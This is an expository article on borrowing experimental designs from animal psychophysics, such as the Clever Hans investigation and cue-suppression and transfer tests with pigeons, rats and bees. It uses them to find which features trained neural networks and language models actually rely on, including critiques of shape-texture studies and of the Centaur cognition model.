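# Methods from animal psychophysics for finding which features a trained model relies on

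## How an animal or a model can succeed by using the wrong cue

Animal psychophysics measures how an animal's responses depend on physical properties of a stimulus that the experimenter controls, such as its brightness, shape or distance. The animal cannot report what it perceives, so the experimenter has to infer it from the animal's behavior. Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem, because a trained neural network, like an animal, can give the right answers for a reason its trainer never intended, and the trainer cannot tell the reason from the right answers alone. Animal researchers call any property of the input that can affect the response a cue, and machine-learning researchers usually call it a feature.

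### Clever Hans

The standard example is Hans, a horse that answered questions by tapping its right forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing him to visitors in a Berlin courtyard in 1904. When asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, Hans tapped 9 times and then 10. He also appeared to read German, tell the time, give the date of any day and pick the discordant note out of a chord. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks that September and found none. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a private code between them.

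Oskar Pfungst, a researcher at the Psychological Institute in Berlin, found the explanation that autumn. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that he began by varying what the questioner knew. He showed Hans numerals on cards that only the horse could see, and mixed these trials with others in which the questioner knew the number, so that the horse's mood or fatigue could not explain a failure. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 when he did not. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men shared their numbers and repeated the problems, he got 29 of 31.

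So Hans needed something from the questioner. To test whether it was something visible, Pfungst put large blinders on the horse and had the questioner stand either out of view or a step further forward, in view. Hans answered correctly in 89% of 56 trials with the questioner in sight and 6% of 35 trials with the questioner out of sight. In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had managed to look. Hans wore the blinders in both positions, so discomfort cannot explain the difference.

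In an earlier test with smaller blinders, Hans kept straining to see around them, so Pfungst classed 39 of the 108 trials as doubtful. Hans answered 72% of those correctly, compared with 24% of the trials in which the questioner was certainly hidden. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as hidden, as von Osten did, would have scored Hans at roughly 53% without sight of the questioner and concluded that he did not need visual signs, when the blinders had only partly removed them.

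Pfungst eventually saw the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up slightly, and Hans stopped. None of them knew they were making these movements. Hans responded just as well when the questioner's back was turned, so he did not need to see the facial expressions that later accounts often mention.

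Pfungst then produced the signal on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4, kept still until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind came out the same way. The horse's admirers had argued that Hans failed with ignorant questioners because he sensed their ignorance and lost respect for them, which fits the card and addition results but does not explain why he would tap 14 for a man who knew that the answer was 7. Pfungst also varied the distance. Hans responded accurately to the head movement at up to three and a half metres, in about a third of trials at four to four and a half, and never beyond that. Von Osten asked most of these questions himself, believing that Pfungst was testing the horse's hearing.

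### Two cues that always agree

Von Osten wanted Hans to use the question, which was the intended cue. Hans instead used the head movement, which was a shortcut, meaning an unintended cue that earns reward in training because it happens to go with the right answer there. As long as the questioner knew the answer, both cues led to the same number of taps, so no number of ordinary performances in the courtyard could have shown which one Hans was using.

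Suppose a trainer wants a pigeon to peck left for circles and right for squares, but every circle in training is red and every square is blue.

| Item | Shown in training? | Response if the bird uses shape | Response if the bird uses colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Yes | Left | Left |
| Blue square | Yes | Right | Right |
| Red square | No | Right | Left |
| Blue circle | No | Left | Right |

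A bird that uses colour and a bird that uses shape will both score 100% on red circles and blue squares, including ones they have never seen before, so testing them on more of these items won't show which cue each bird uses. Occasional disagreement between the cues helps little. If shape always gives the right answer and colour agrees with it on all but a fraction ε of the items, a bird that uses only colour has an accuracy of 1 − ε, or 99% when ε = 0.01. The two birds respond differently only to red squares and blue circles. An experimenter can include a few of these items among the ordinary trials as probe trials, usually without informative feedback, because rewarding one response would teach the bird the rule under test.

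When the evidence supports two hypotheses equally well, philosophers of science call this underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* treats it as a major problem for the study of animal minds, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

Neural networks can learn to rely on the wrong cue because of how they are trained and tested. A network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as the label "cow". Training shows the network many examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors (or, in reinforcement learning, to raise a reward). The error score depends only on whether the label was right, not on which property of the image the network used to produce it. Developers then usually test the network on examples held back at random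 from the same collection, where every accidental agreement between cues is still present.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy problem. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues separated the two classes: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers moved the objects to other places, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to use location.

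This also happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals. Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint, though this story comes from a colleague's recollection rather than a published experiment.

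More capable models can also reach the right answer by using the wrong cue. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, reports a test of OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models on puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. This suggests that the models produced a fair share of their correct grids without using the intended concept, though 70% is only a rough guide because a model's stated rule may not be the one that produced its answer.

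Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability where shortcut learning would explain the result. They adapt this advice from Morgan's canon, a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for animal research more than a century ago. The advice is a sound guard against wishful thinking, but it is more doubtful as a reason to conclude that the network used a shortcut. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a simple explanation needs evidence of its own and should not be accepted just because it is simple. Pfungst had that evidence, because he found the head movement and used it to make the horse give wrong answers.

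### Reliance, preference and mere presence

Pfungst's blinder test also suggests how to define what it means to rely on a cue. A subject relies on a cue to the extent that its responses change when someone changes the cue and holds everything else fixed. Where the response can be right or wrong, a convenient measure is

reliance on a cue = accuracy on intact items − accuracy on the same items with the cue altered.

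In the tests with large blinders, Hans's accuracy was 89% when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not, a difference of 83 percentage points. The definition requires an intervention because observing that responses correlate with a cue establishes very little. In training, they correlate with every cue that agrees with the right answer.

Preference is a different quantity that describes which of two cues determines the decision when they point to different answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) explains that, for images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, researchers usually report the share n_s / (n_s + n_t), where n_s is the number of decisions that match the shape and n_t is the number that match the texture.

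An animal can always prefer one cue and still show no measured reliance on it. Suppose a pigeon tells red squares from blue circles by colour, but uses shape when there is no colour. Its preference for colour is total. Yet if the experimenter makes every item grey, the pigeon still gets them all right by using shape, so its measured reliance on colour is zero. If the experimenter had swapped red and blue instead, every response would have flipped. A figure for reliance therefore means little without a description of the change that produced it.

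Researchers disagree about whether image networks rely more on shape or texture. Convolutional networks (a common design for image recognition) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, often follow texture when the two conflict. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert et al., 2025) instead measured reliance by suppressing one kind of information at a time, and found that such networks lost more accuracy without shape than without texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo et al., 2026) objects that the two kinds of suppression had not damaged the images equally. When the damage was roughly matched, texture mattered more in all five convolutional networks tested.

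A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output. Jiang and colleagues note that a network's intermediate layers may still encode an object's shape even when texture decides the output. Similarly, Hans could hear the questions, and von Osten was convinced that hearing them was essential, but the sound made no difference to the horse's tapping. Pfungst got equally good answers when he asked nothing, either aloud or in his head.

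### The case for borrowing from animal research

Pfungst could not ask Hans what it was attending to, and he knew nothing useful about its brain, so he controlled which cues reached the horse and counted its taps. An experimenter can study a network the same way, without access to its weights. A language model can answer questions about itself, but its answers are also trained outputs, and the experimenter has to check them like any others.

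In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) draw five principles from animal research for testing large language models. The first is to design control conditions adversarially, by thinking of rival explanations for one's own result and testing them. They cite chimpanzees that scored above 90% at picking the image that matched a sample. Further controls showed that the animals had learned 17 separate responses by rote and had no general idea of matching.

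The next principle is robustness to changes in the stimuli, which can take several attempts to achieve. Researchers who wanted to know whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture first had to make sure the animals couldn't rely on total dark area instead. Their correction made the size of each item informative, and they ended up with seven sets of stimuli. Rane and colleagues also advise experimenters to study the kinds of error a subject makes as well as its score, and to separate claims about behaviour from claims about mechanism. Their last principle is to give the subject a task it can perceive and carry out. They tried the principles on GPT-4o with a test of transitive inference, which means inferring "A beats C" from "A beats B" and "B beats C".

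That last principle guards against the opposite of the error people made with Hans. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, argue that tests designed for humans can lead researchers to credit a machine with too little as well as too much. In their example, early experimenters hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of a dog's sight, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, and the experimenters concluded that dogs could not keep track of hidden objects. Later work found that the container had been distracting them, and dogs did better on other tests. Language models have had similar trouble with arithmetic on long numbers, partly because they receive text in chunks of several characters, which can split a number in awkward places. Splitting the digits differently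 greatly improved their results, so researchers need controls when a model fails a test as well as when it passes.

Some researchers think language models are too unlike any living creature for methods designed for non-linguistic subjects to be worth the effort, because the models learn from enormous amounts of text and depend on language for nearly everything they do. Rane and colleagues reply that animal researchers already study extremely varied kinds of intelligence and have found experimental designs that work across them. They concede that the methods may be less useful with language models than they hope.

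The reply is reasonable but incomplete, since the animals in question, though varied, are all products of evolution. A better defence is that the designs assume very little about the subject. To compare responses with and without a cue, an experimenter only needs to control the input and record the output, whether the subject is an animal or a network. Networks are in some ways easier to study. Voudouris and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, point out that researchers can reset an AI system, retrain it on different data or rerun it thousands of times, which nobody can do with a chimpanzee. Some researchers have already applied whole animal protocols to models. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests language models on published rodent experiments, with only a numerical reward as feedback.

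The objection applies more strongly to choosing which cues to test. An experimenter can remove or vary only cues that somebody has thought of. Hans's observers suspected von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat, smell, body heat and rays from the brain, and an experienced circus manager watched for signals but missed the right one. Guessing may be harder still with networks, because they can use fine image patterns that people can barely see. Experimenters have six main designs for narrowing the search: removing or equalising a cue, testing on new examples, setting two cues against each other, masking stimuli at random, changing one feature in steps, and changing the value of the reward.

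## Removing or equalising a cue

A suppression test removes, weakens or equalises one cue and measures the loss of accuracy. Pfungst ran such a test when he used blinders to hide the questioner from Hans while leaving the spoken question unchanged. The experimenter first names a rival cue, meaning anything other than the intended cue that could produce the right answers. The experimenter then removes the rival cue or makes it the same for every choice, and checks that the other cues are unaffected. If accuracy falls sharply, the subject probably relied on the rival cue. If accuracy holds, the subject can manage without that cue but may still have been using it.

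### Making a cue useless

Some cues are impossible to remove. A blue card always has some brightness, so a colour-blind animal could tell it from a white card by its shade alone. Karl von Frisch, an Austrian zoologist, faced this problem shortly before the First World War, when the ophthalmologist Carl von Hess maintained that bees were colour-blind. Von Frisch fed bees sugar water on a blue card, then laid a blue card among grey cards graded from white to black, with no food on any of them. The bees still went to the blue card.

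A colour-blind bee would have confused the blue card with whichever grey looked equally bright to it. Von Frisch did not need to know which grey that was, because his series covered the whole range of brightness, as long as the steps were small enough for one card to come close to matching the blue. Bees he trained on red did confuse it with black and dark grey. This made the bees' success with blue more convincing, because it showed that the test could detect when bees could not see a colour.

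Number is harder to isolate than colour, which is why Brannon and Terrace needed seven sets of pictures for the macaque experiments that Rane and colleagues describe. If every item in a picture has the same area a, then n items cover an area of na, and a monkey can succeed by choosing the picture with the larger total area. If the experimenter fixes the total area at A, each item has an area of A/n, and the monkey can succeed by looking for smaller items. No set of pictures can equalise both total area and average item area while number varies, because total area is the number of items multiplied by their average area. Fixing the total area can also leave edge length as a cue, since n equal circles with total area A have a combined edge length of 2√(πAn), which grows with n.

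Brannon and Terrace added pictures in which the size of the items varied almost at random, so that size no longer predicted number. Each of their seven sets of pictures blocked some way of succeeding without using number. A monkey could in principle pass all seven by switching cues, but it would have to work out which cue was valid in each set, whereas number was valid in all of them.

### Why two experiments on rats disagreed

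Minini and Jeffery trained rats to choose between a white square and a downward-pointing white triangle, shown side by side on a black touchscreen. The shapes had equal area and brightness, so neither cue could distinguish them. The rats learned the task and could still do it when both shapes were rotated by up to 50 or 60 degrees. But the triangle had little white near its bottom point, so the square always had more white in the lower part of the display. Minini and Jeffery moved, rotated and dimmed the shapes to test whether the rats relied on this difference. *Invariant visual object recognition and shape processing in rats* (Zoccolan, 2015) describes the results.

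| Change to the shapes | Effect on the lower part of the display | Rats' performance |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle moved up | Square still has more white | No drop |
| Square moved up | Triangle has more white | Slightly below chance |
| Triangle turned to point up | Difference shrinks | Dropped |
| Triangle turned to point up and square turned into a diamond | Triangle has more white | Rats often chose the wrong shape |
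| Square dimmed to match the triangle's light in the lower part | Square still has the larger white area | No drop |

Minini and Jeffery concluded that the rats were mostly comparing the lower parts of the two shapes. The result with the dimmed square suggests they were comparing the size of the bright area there rather than its brightness. Two pictures that are matched on a cue overall can therefore still differ on it in one region.

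Simpson and Gaffan, by contrast, found that rats could still tell scenes apart without clear differences in the objects' area or grey level. Each trial showed a constant scene and a new one on screens at the ends of a Y-shaped maze's arms, and the rats had to learn either to approach or to avoid the constant scene. The scenes contained objects such as ellipses, polygons and text characters, in matching positions. Rats scored above 80% when the experimenters roughly equalised the objects' area, their grey level, or the product of the two, in separate tests. They also succeeded when all three were equalised at once.

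Simpson and Gaffan then weakened the differences in shape. Performance fell when the new scene contained objects of the same type as the constant scene, such as ellipses of different proportions. Adding a difference in size did not help the rats. Together, the two manipulations give much stronger evidence that the rats used shape than the matched scenes alone, because performance held up without the rival cues and fell when shape became less useful.

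Zoccolan attributes the disagreement to task design. Minini and Jeffery's rats saw a single pair of shapes throughout training, so comparing the lower parts always earned the reward. For Simpson and Gaffan's rats, one of the two scenes changed on every trial, so comparing brightness in one region would often have failed. Krechevsky's work from the 1930s fits this explanation. Rats he trained to tell rows of small squares from columns later preferred continuous stripes that ran in the rewarded direction. Rats that had learned to tell the rows or columns from an X made of fewer squares showed no such preference. They could have solved that task by overall brightness, without noticing direction.

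The two experiments' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. As Zoccolan points out, a rat that used only the lower part of the display should have reversed its choices when the square moved up, but performance fell only slightly below chance. The rats clearly reversed their choices with the diamond, whose lower half also resembled the triangle they had learned. So shape probably had some influence even on Minini and Jeffery's rats. Their experiment measured what rats relied on after one kind of training, not what rats are able to perceive.

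### Removing shape and texture from photographs

The dispute over whether image networks rely more on shape or texture depends heavily on the third step of a suppression test, which is checking what the change has spared. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape by cutting photographs into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid disrupts an object's overall outline, which they call global shape, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up its parts, or local shape. They suppressed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths away fine detail but keeps strong edges, and suppressed colour by turning the photographs grey.

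They measured how much shape and texture remained after each change to 800 photographs. They estimated texture from the variation in brightness within small areas and the amount of fine detail, and shape by comparing edges and brightness gradients before and after the change. On a scale where the original photograph scores 1, the bilateral filter left shape at 0.80 and texture at 0.52. A simpler blur reduced texture further, to 0.19, but also cut shape to 0.36, so a drop in accuracy after that blur could have come from the loss of either cue. Shuffling the cells of a six-by-six grid left texture at 1.00 and shape at 0.18.

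Twenty people and a range of networks then sorted the same photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or airplane. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then saw a burst of visual noise, and then chose a category from a list. No one saw two versions of the same image. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. ResNet50 is a widely used convolutional network, and CLIP is a network trained on images paired with text.

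| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy after filtering reduced texture and 28% after shuffling disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, but their own checks weaken this conclusion. The filter left about half of the texture in place, while the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, the kind of unequal damage that Jiang and colleagues objected to. The comparison between people and networks is safer because both saw identical images. The size of the gap between them still depends on the scoring, since a network's answer counted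 as correct only if it gave the category a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues counted the network's top choice instead, the accuracy it kept after shuffling rose from 28% to 36%, still far below the human 76%.

The researchers also trained ResNet50 on other kinds of images. On most medical datasets, the networks lost the most when colour was removed, while networks trained on satellite and aerial photographs were the most sensitive to the loss of texture. Fields and residential areas often differ in surface pattern and have no characteristic outline. As with the rats, the same learner came to rely on different cues when the task changed.

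### Withholding part of a language model's input

An experimenter can suppress a cue in a language model's input by deleting or replacing part of the text. Researchers often reverse the usual test by removing the information that the intended solution needs and checking whether the model still succeeds. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, explain that a model that still beats chance must be using some other cue. In multiple-choice reading tests, for example, "all of the above" is often the right answer when it is offered. A model can learn to favour that option without using the passage, and models trained on such tests do pick it even when it is wrong.

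These partial-input tests come in two forms. If a new model trained on the incomplete text succeeds, the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model trained on the complete text may not use it. Giving the incomplete text to an already trained model, as researchers did with Centaur, comes closer to measuring how much that model relies on the shortcut.

Centaur is a language model that cognitive scientists trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its training data, Psych-101, records as text more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Each prompt describes the task and then lists, for each trial, what a participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened. Centaur predicted the next key press better than models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

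Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task information from the choice history. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when the prompt contained no psychological task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the choice history. Xie and Zhu concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the sequence of choices, and that it may have learned a shortcut that does not depend on the task.

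Liu and Ding tested Centaur on the four tasks it predicted best. They deleted the instructions, kept only the key presses, or replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. With only the key presses, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. With the instructions deleted or replaced, it beat them on all four. Liu and Ding took this as evidence that Centaur does not truly understand instructions.

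That goes further than the results allow. A model can beat a rival and still lose accuracy, and Centaur did significantly worse in all three altered conditions than with the original prompts, so it was using some of what the researchers removed. The instruction to output J is also a doubtful test, because the prompt still listed the participant's earlier choices. If those included other keys, they were good evidence that the participant was not following the instruction, and a model that predicts human behaviour ought to take them into account. People's choices also depend on their earlier choices, so using the sequence is a shortcut only if the trainer wanted a model of how people respond to the task itself.

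A detailed response came from outside the team that built Centaur. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments. They wanted to separate two explanations that earlier tests had run together: the models might use only the sequence of choices, or they might use the layout of the prompt without using its content. So they added a condition that kept the layout of every trial but replaced the details with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points". They measured how much of the models' predictive success survived as

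R = (ln k − L_altered) / (ln k − L_original),

where k is the number of possible responses and L is the average negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what the person actually did. Guessing evenly among k responses gives a penalty of ln k, so R is 1 when nothing is lost and 0 at chance.

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
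| Details of stimuli and feedback also made vague | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a minimal statement of the options | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions reduced performance only slightly, as Liu and Ding had found. The details of what participants saw and what feedback they received accounted for 75.7% of the total loss. Xie and Zhu's result held for the two sequential tasks they had examined but not for the average task. These findings are good evidence that models trained the way Centaur was use more than the history of choices, although Oh and Gobet tested models with at most 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and Centaur has 70 billion.

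The negative scores are a reason to treat the 75.7% as an upper limit. Suppose there are two possible responses, so that giving each a probability of one half yields a penalty of 0.693, and the model's penalty with the complete prompt is 0.50. An R of −0.12 then means a penalty of about 0.716. A model that had only lost useful information could still have scored 0.693 by giving both responses equal probability. The higher penalty means the model gave too much probability to the wrong responses, perhaps because the vague prompts were unlike anything in its training.

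### When a drop has another cause

An altered input may lack a cue, but it is also unfamiliar, and either could lower accuracy. Shuffling the pieces of a photograph creates straight edges between them, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such artefacts may affect a network separately from the loss of shape. Familiarity with altered images can also hide a network's reliance on a cue. Modern training often includes deliberately damaged images, such as ones with a square cut out, and some of this damage resembles the shuffling. ResNet50's improvement from 28% to 62% could mean that modern training made it less reliant on local shape, or that it made the network better at handling damaged images.

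One remedy is a control image that is equally strange but keeps the cue. In *Peck tracking* (2009), Dittrich, Rose and colleagues trained six pigeons to choose pictures that contained people. They then removed a third of the human figure from each of ten pictures, including the head in five and only other parts of the body in the other five. The pigeons did significantly worse when the head was missing, but not when the other parts were. Both sets showed mutilated people on a new background, so strangeness alone does not explain the difference. A comparable control for the shuffled photographs would draw the same grid of edges across the image but leave every piece in place.

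Dittrich and colleagues also point out that an animal that is still rewarded on altered pictures may learn a new strategy from the remaining information. Its accuracy would then recover, and the experimenter would underestimate how much it had relied on the missing cue. A network with fixed weights doesn't learn from one test image to the next, although a language model can still adjust to feedback within a long prompt.

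### When two cues are each enough

A network can use a cue that it doesn't need, like the pigeon that chose by colour but could fall back on shape. Suppose a network has to choose between left and right using two cues, a and b. Each cue is +1 when the correct answer is "right" and −1 when it is "left", so the cues always agree. The network computes a score s = 3a + b, answers "right" when s is positive, and converts s into a probability of "right" using 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Removing a cue means setting it to zero. When the correct answer is "right", the results are as follows.

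| Cues present | Score | Probability given to the right answer | Accuracy over many items |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 98% | 100% |
| b only | 1 | 73% | 100% |
| a only | 3 | 95% | 100% |
| Neither | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Removing cue a or cue b alone doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 50 percentage points. An experimenter who tested the cues separately would conclude that neither mattered and might look for a third cue that doesn't exist.

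The experimenter can avoid the mistake in two ways. One is to record the network's probabilities as well as its answers, since here the probability falls from 98% to 73% when a is missing. The other is to remove cues in combination. Burgert and colleagues tested some combinations and found that networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of work, because k cues require 2^k conditions, or 64 for six cues.

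Brown and Dooling found a related effect in budgerigars. According to Dittrich and colleagues, the birds ignored some features when those features varied together with others, but used them when they varied alone. A cue that appears to have no influence in one set of stimuli may therefore be used when the other cues stop being useful. Similarly, if researchers remove a shortcut from the training data, a model may come to rely on a second shortcut that had shown no measurable effect.

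### Naming the cue

An experimenter who suspects that a pneumonia detector is using the metal token on a hospital's X-rays can cover the token and count the errors. The same method works for any cue that someone can name and alter without changing much else. But even careful experimenters miss cues. Minini and Jeffery matched the area and brightness of their shapes before training began, and the rats still found a difference in the lower part of the screen. The seven sets of pictures for the macaques likewise ruled out only the strategies that Brannon and Terrace had thought of.

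The subject's behaviour sometimes suggests what to remove. Dittrich and colleagues' pigeons could earn food by pecking anywhere on the correct picture, but all six pecked at the people's heads more often than expected by chance, so the researchers chose to remove the heads. The pecks indicated only a location. The researchers would have needed a separate suppression test for each of the head's outline, colour and texture to find out which the birds were using.

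## Transfer to new examples

Unlike a suppression test, a transfer test does not require the experimenter to name a cue first. The experimenter trains the subject on one set of examples and then presents new ones, to which the intended rule applies but memorised answers do not. Performance should stay about the same if the subject has learned the rule and fall to chance if it has only memorised answers.

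Memorisation is easy to mistake for a rule, as it was with the chimpanzees that seemed to match pictures to a sample. Farrer, who trained the three animals, used only a few problems, and each always appeared in the same arrangement. Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos (1975), in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey*, describe what happened when Farrer left out the sample: the chimpanzees still chose correctly, because they had memorised the answer to each arrangement. Shuffling the order of the trials made no difference, but fading out part of an arrangement or turning the symbols into their mirror images lowered the animals' scores. (Bruner and colleagues count 24 arrangements and Rane and colleagues count 17.)

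Bruner and colleagues ran into the same problem with rhesus monkeys. They gave 21 monkeys a set of 40 two-choice problems in fixed arrangements. Eleven memorised the answers and ten learned to match. Both groups needed about the same number of trials to get clearly above chance, so learning speed did not distinguish them. Another monkey practised 200 four-choice problems for almost three months and then got 98% right with no sample on display. Memorisation stopped only when the researchers used every version of each problem, varying which picture was correct and where each picture appeared, and presented them in random order. None of the 13 monkeys trained this way from the start memorised the answers.

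In *Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection*, Elliker, Sommerville and colleagues (2014) trained dogs to pick the urine of a man with prostate cancer from a row of samples. Their best dog, a Labrador, chose correctly in 80% of its last 30 training runs before its first test. It also once got 6 out of 8 right with samples from new donors, and the team was convinced that it could smell cancer. They then tested it on 15 rows of four samples, all from new donors, with nobody present who knew the answers. The dog got 2 right, compared with about 4 expected from guessing. After eight more months of training, it got 2 out of 16. Elliker and colleagues think the dog had memorised the smell of individual donors, which they had not expected because they assumed there were too many donors for a dog to remember.

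### How to withhold the answers

*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) shows how much feedback on altered images can raise a subject's score. Pigeons that had learned to peck one button for benign breast tissue and another for malignant tissue scored 94% on the original images, but only 79% and 73% on two sets of heavily compressed copies. After 15 days of feedback on the copies, they scored 92% and 90%. Giving feedback during the test would therefore soon have hidden most of the original drop.

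Karl Lashley, who studied rat vision in the 1930s, trained rats to jump from a stand at one of two cards. The correct card fell back and let the rat through to food, while the wrong card stayed fixed and the rat dropped into a net. When he tested the rats with altered patterns, he rewarded either choice with food so that the tests wouldn't teach them the answers.

Zoccolan explains that rewarding every jump can bias the result in either direction. A rat that picks the correct pattern by luck is fed and may keep picking it, which looks like transfer. Another rat may discover that every jump is rewarded and start jumping to the same side each time. Lashley saw rats do this even with figures that had given perfect transfer in earlier tests. Zoccolan considers the method acceptable if experimenters average over several animals, so that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Averaging corrects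 for lucky first choices, because about as many guessing rats will start with the wrong pattern and stick to it. But it can't correct for side habits, which can only lower a good score, because a rat that always jumps left will score about 50% whatever it knows.

The experimenter can instead give no feedback and go on to the next trial. The subject then can't learn the answers, but it may lose interest in stimuli that never bring food. Pusch, Packheiser and colleagues (2022), in *Digital embryos*, trained eight pigeons to sort computer-generated shapes into two families. During training, they gradually reduced the chance of a reward for a correct answer to 60%, so the birds were used to going unrewarded. Even so, four of the eight stopped pecking when the researchers introduced new shapes without feedback. When the researchers repeated the test with food for every choice, all eight birds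 responded, averaging 91.4% correct on the new shapes and 91.8% on the familiar ones. The four birds that had kept working without feedback scored almost the same under both procedures, so the choice of procedure probably matters less for accuracy than for keeping animals in the experiment.

Experimenters can also count only the first response to each new example, before any reward could have affected it. Katz, Wright and Bodily, in *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning*, recommend this, or a statistical check that performance stayed stable, when experimenters have so few new stimuli that they must repeat them. Counting only first responses leaves little data. With 20 new images and two choices, an animal that guesses has a 6% chance of getting 14 or more right, so an animal needs 15 correct answers to make guessing an unlikely explanation. First responses can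 also underestimate what an animal has learned. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that pigeons tend to fear anything new, and that their accuracy usually drops at first when the stimuli change.

Most of these problems do not arise with a network whose weights are fixed, and it needs no motivation or food to keep responding. The difficulty is finding examples that are really new, especially for a language model, whose training text may include published tests and their answers.

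### Rats that recognised new views

Zoccolan and colleagues combined several of these safeguards to test whether rats could recognise an object from a new viewpoint. The rats learned to report which of two computer-rendered objects they saw by touching a left or right sensor. Each trial showed only one object, so the rats couldn't compare the two side by side, as Minini and Jeffery's rats could. They first practised with changes in size and rotation separately. Then they saw every combination of the two, 108 object views in all, most of them new. For about 11% of the new views, the rats got no feedback; the object disappeared and the rat could start the next trial. Each rat had a different block of no-feedback views.

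Zoccolan reports that the rats got about 75% right on views with or without feedback. If they had been learning the answer to each view separately, they should have done better on the views with feedback. They also performed well above chance the first time they saw each new view. The researchers then changed the lighting and tilted the objects up or down, always without feedback. The rats scored above chance in all but one of these 30 conditions.

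The rats in that experiment might have learned to treat the no-feedback views differently, which would have lowered their scores. They had also practised with so many altered views that the experiment could not show how well they would recognise an object without that practice. Tafazoli, Zoccolan and colleagues therefore used priming, an indirect test in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. They trained rats to sort shapes that blended the two objects in different proportions. Just before some blends, they flashed one of the original objects for about 50 milliseconds, which made the rats more likely to report that object. Most new views of the objects had the same effect, so the rats must have perceived some similarity between the new and familiar views without being trained on the new ones.

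When the researchers later had the rats identify the same views and gave them feedback, the rats' first ten responses to each view were more accurate for views that had produced stronger priming. Once the rats were familiar with the views, they got 80–90% right and the relationship disappeared, because feedback had hidden the differences the researchers wanted to measure.

These results make memorisation a poor explanation, but they don't show which features the rats used. Zoccolan's group compared the images pixel by pixel and with a simple model of early visual processing. On both measures, two views of the same object usually differed more than matching views of the two objects, so crude similarity is unlikely to explain the results. *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats* analysed this and other experiments and reached a more modest conclusion about the animals'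 abilities. It found that the middle layers of an image network were enough to account for the rats' tolerance of changes, and that rat vision was less abstract than primate vision.

### The number of training examples

An animal that memorises must store a new answer for every problem the trainer adds, while an animal that learns a rule can apply it to all of them. Bodily, Katz and Wright tested whether this difference affects what pigeons learn. In a matching task like Farrer's, they varied the number of stimuli from 24 to 768 and kept the procedure and type of stimulus the same. According to Rane and colleagues, the pigeons memorised when the set was small and switched to a matching rule when it was large. A researcher who had used only the small set might have concluded that pigeons could not learn to match.

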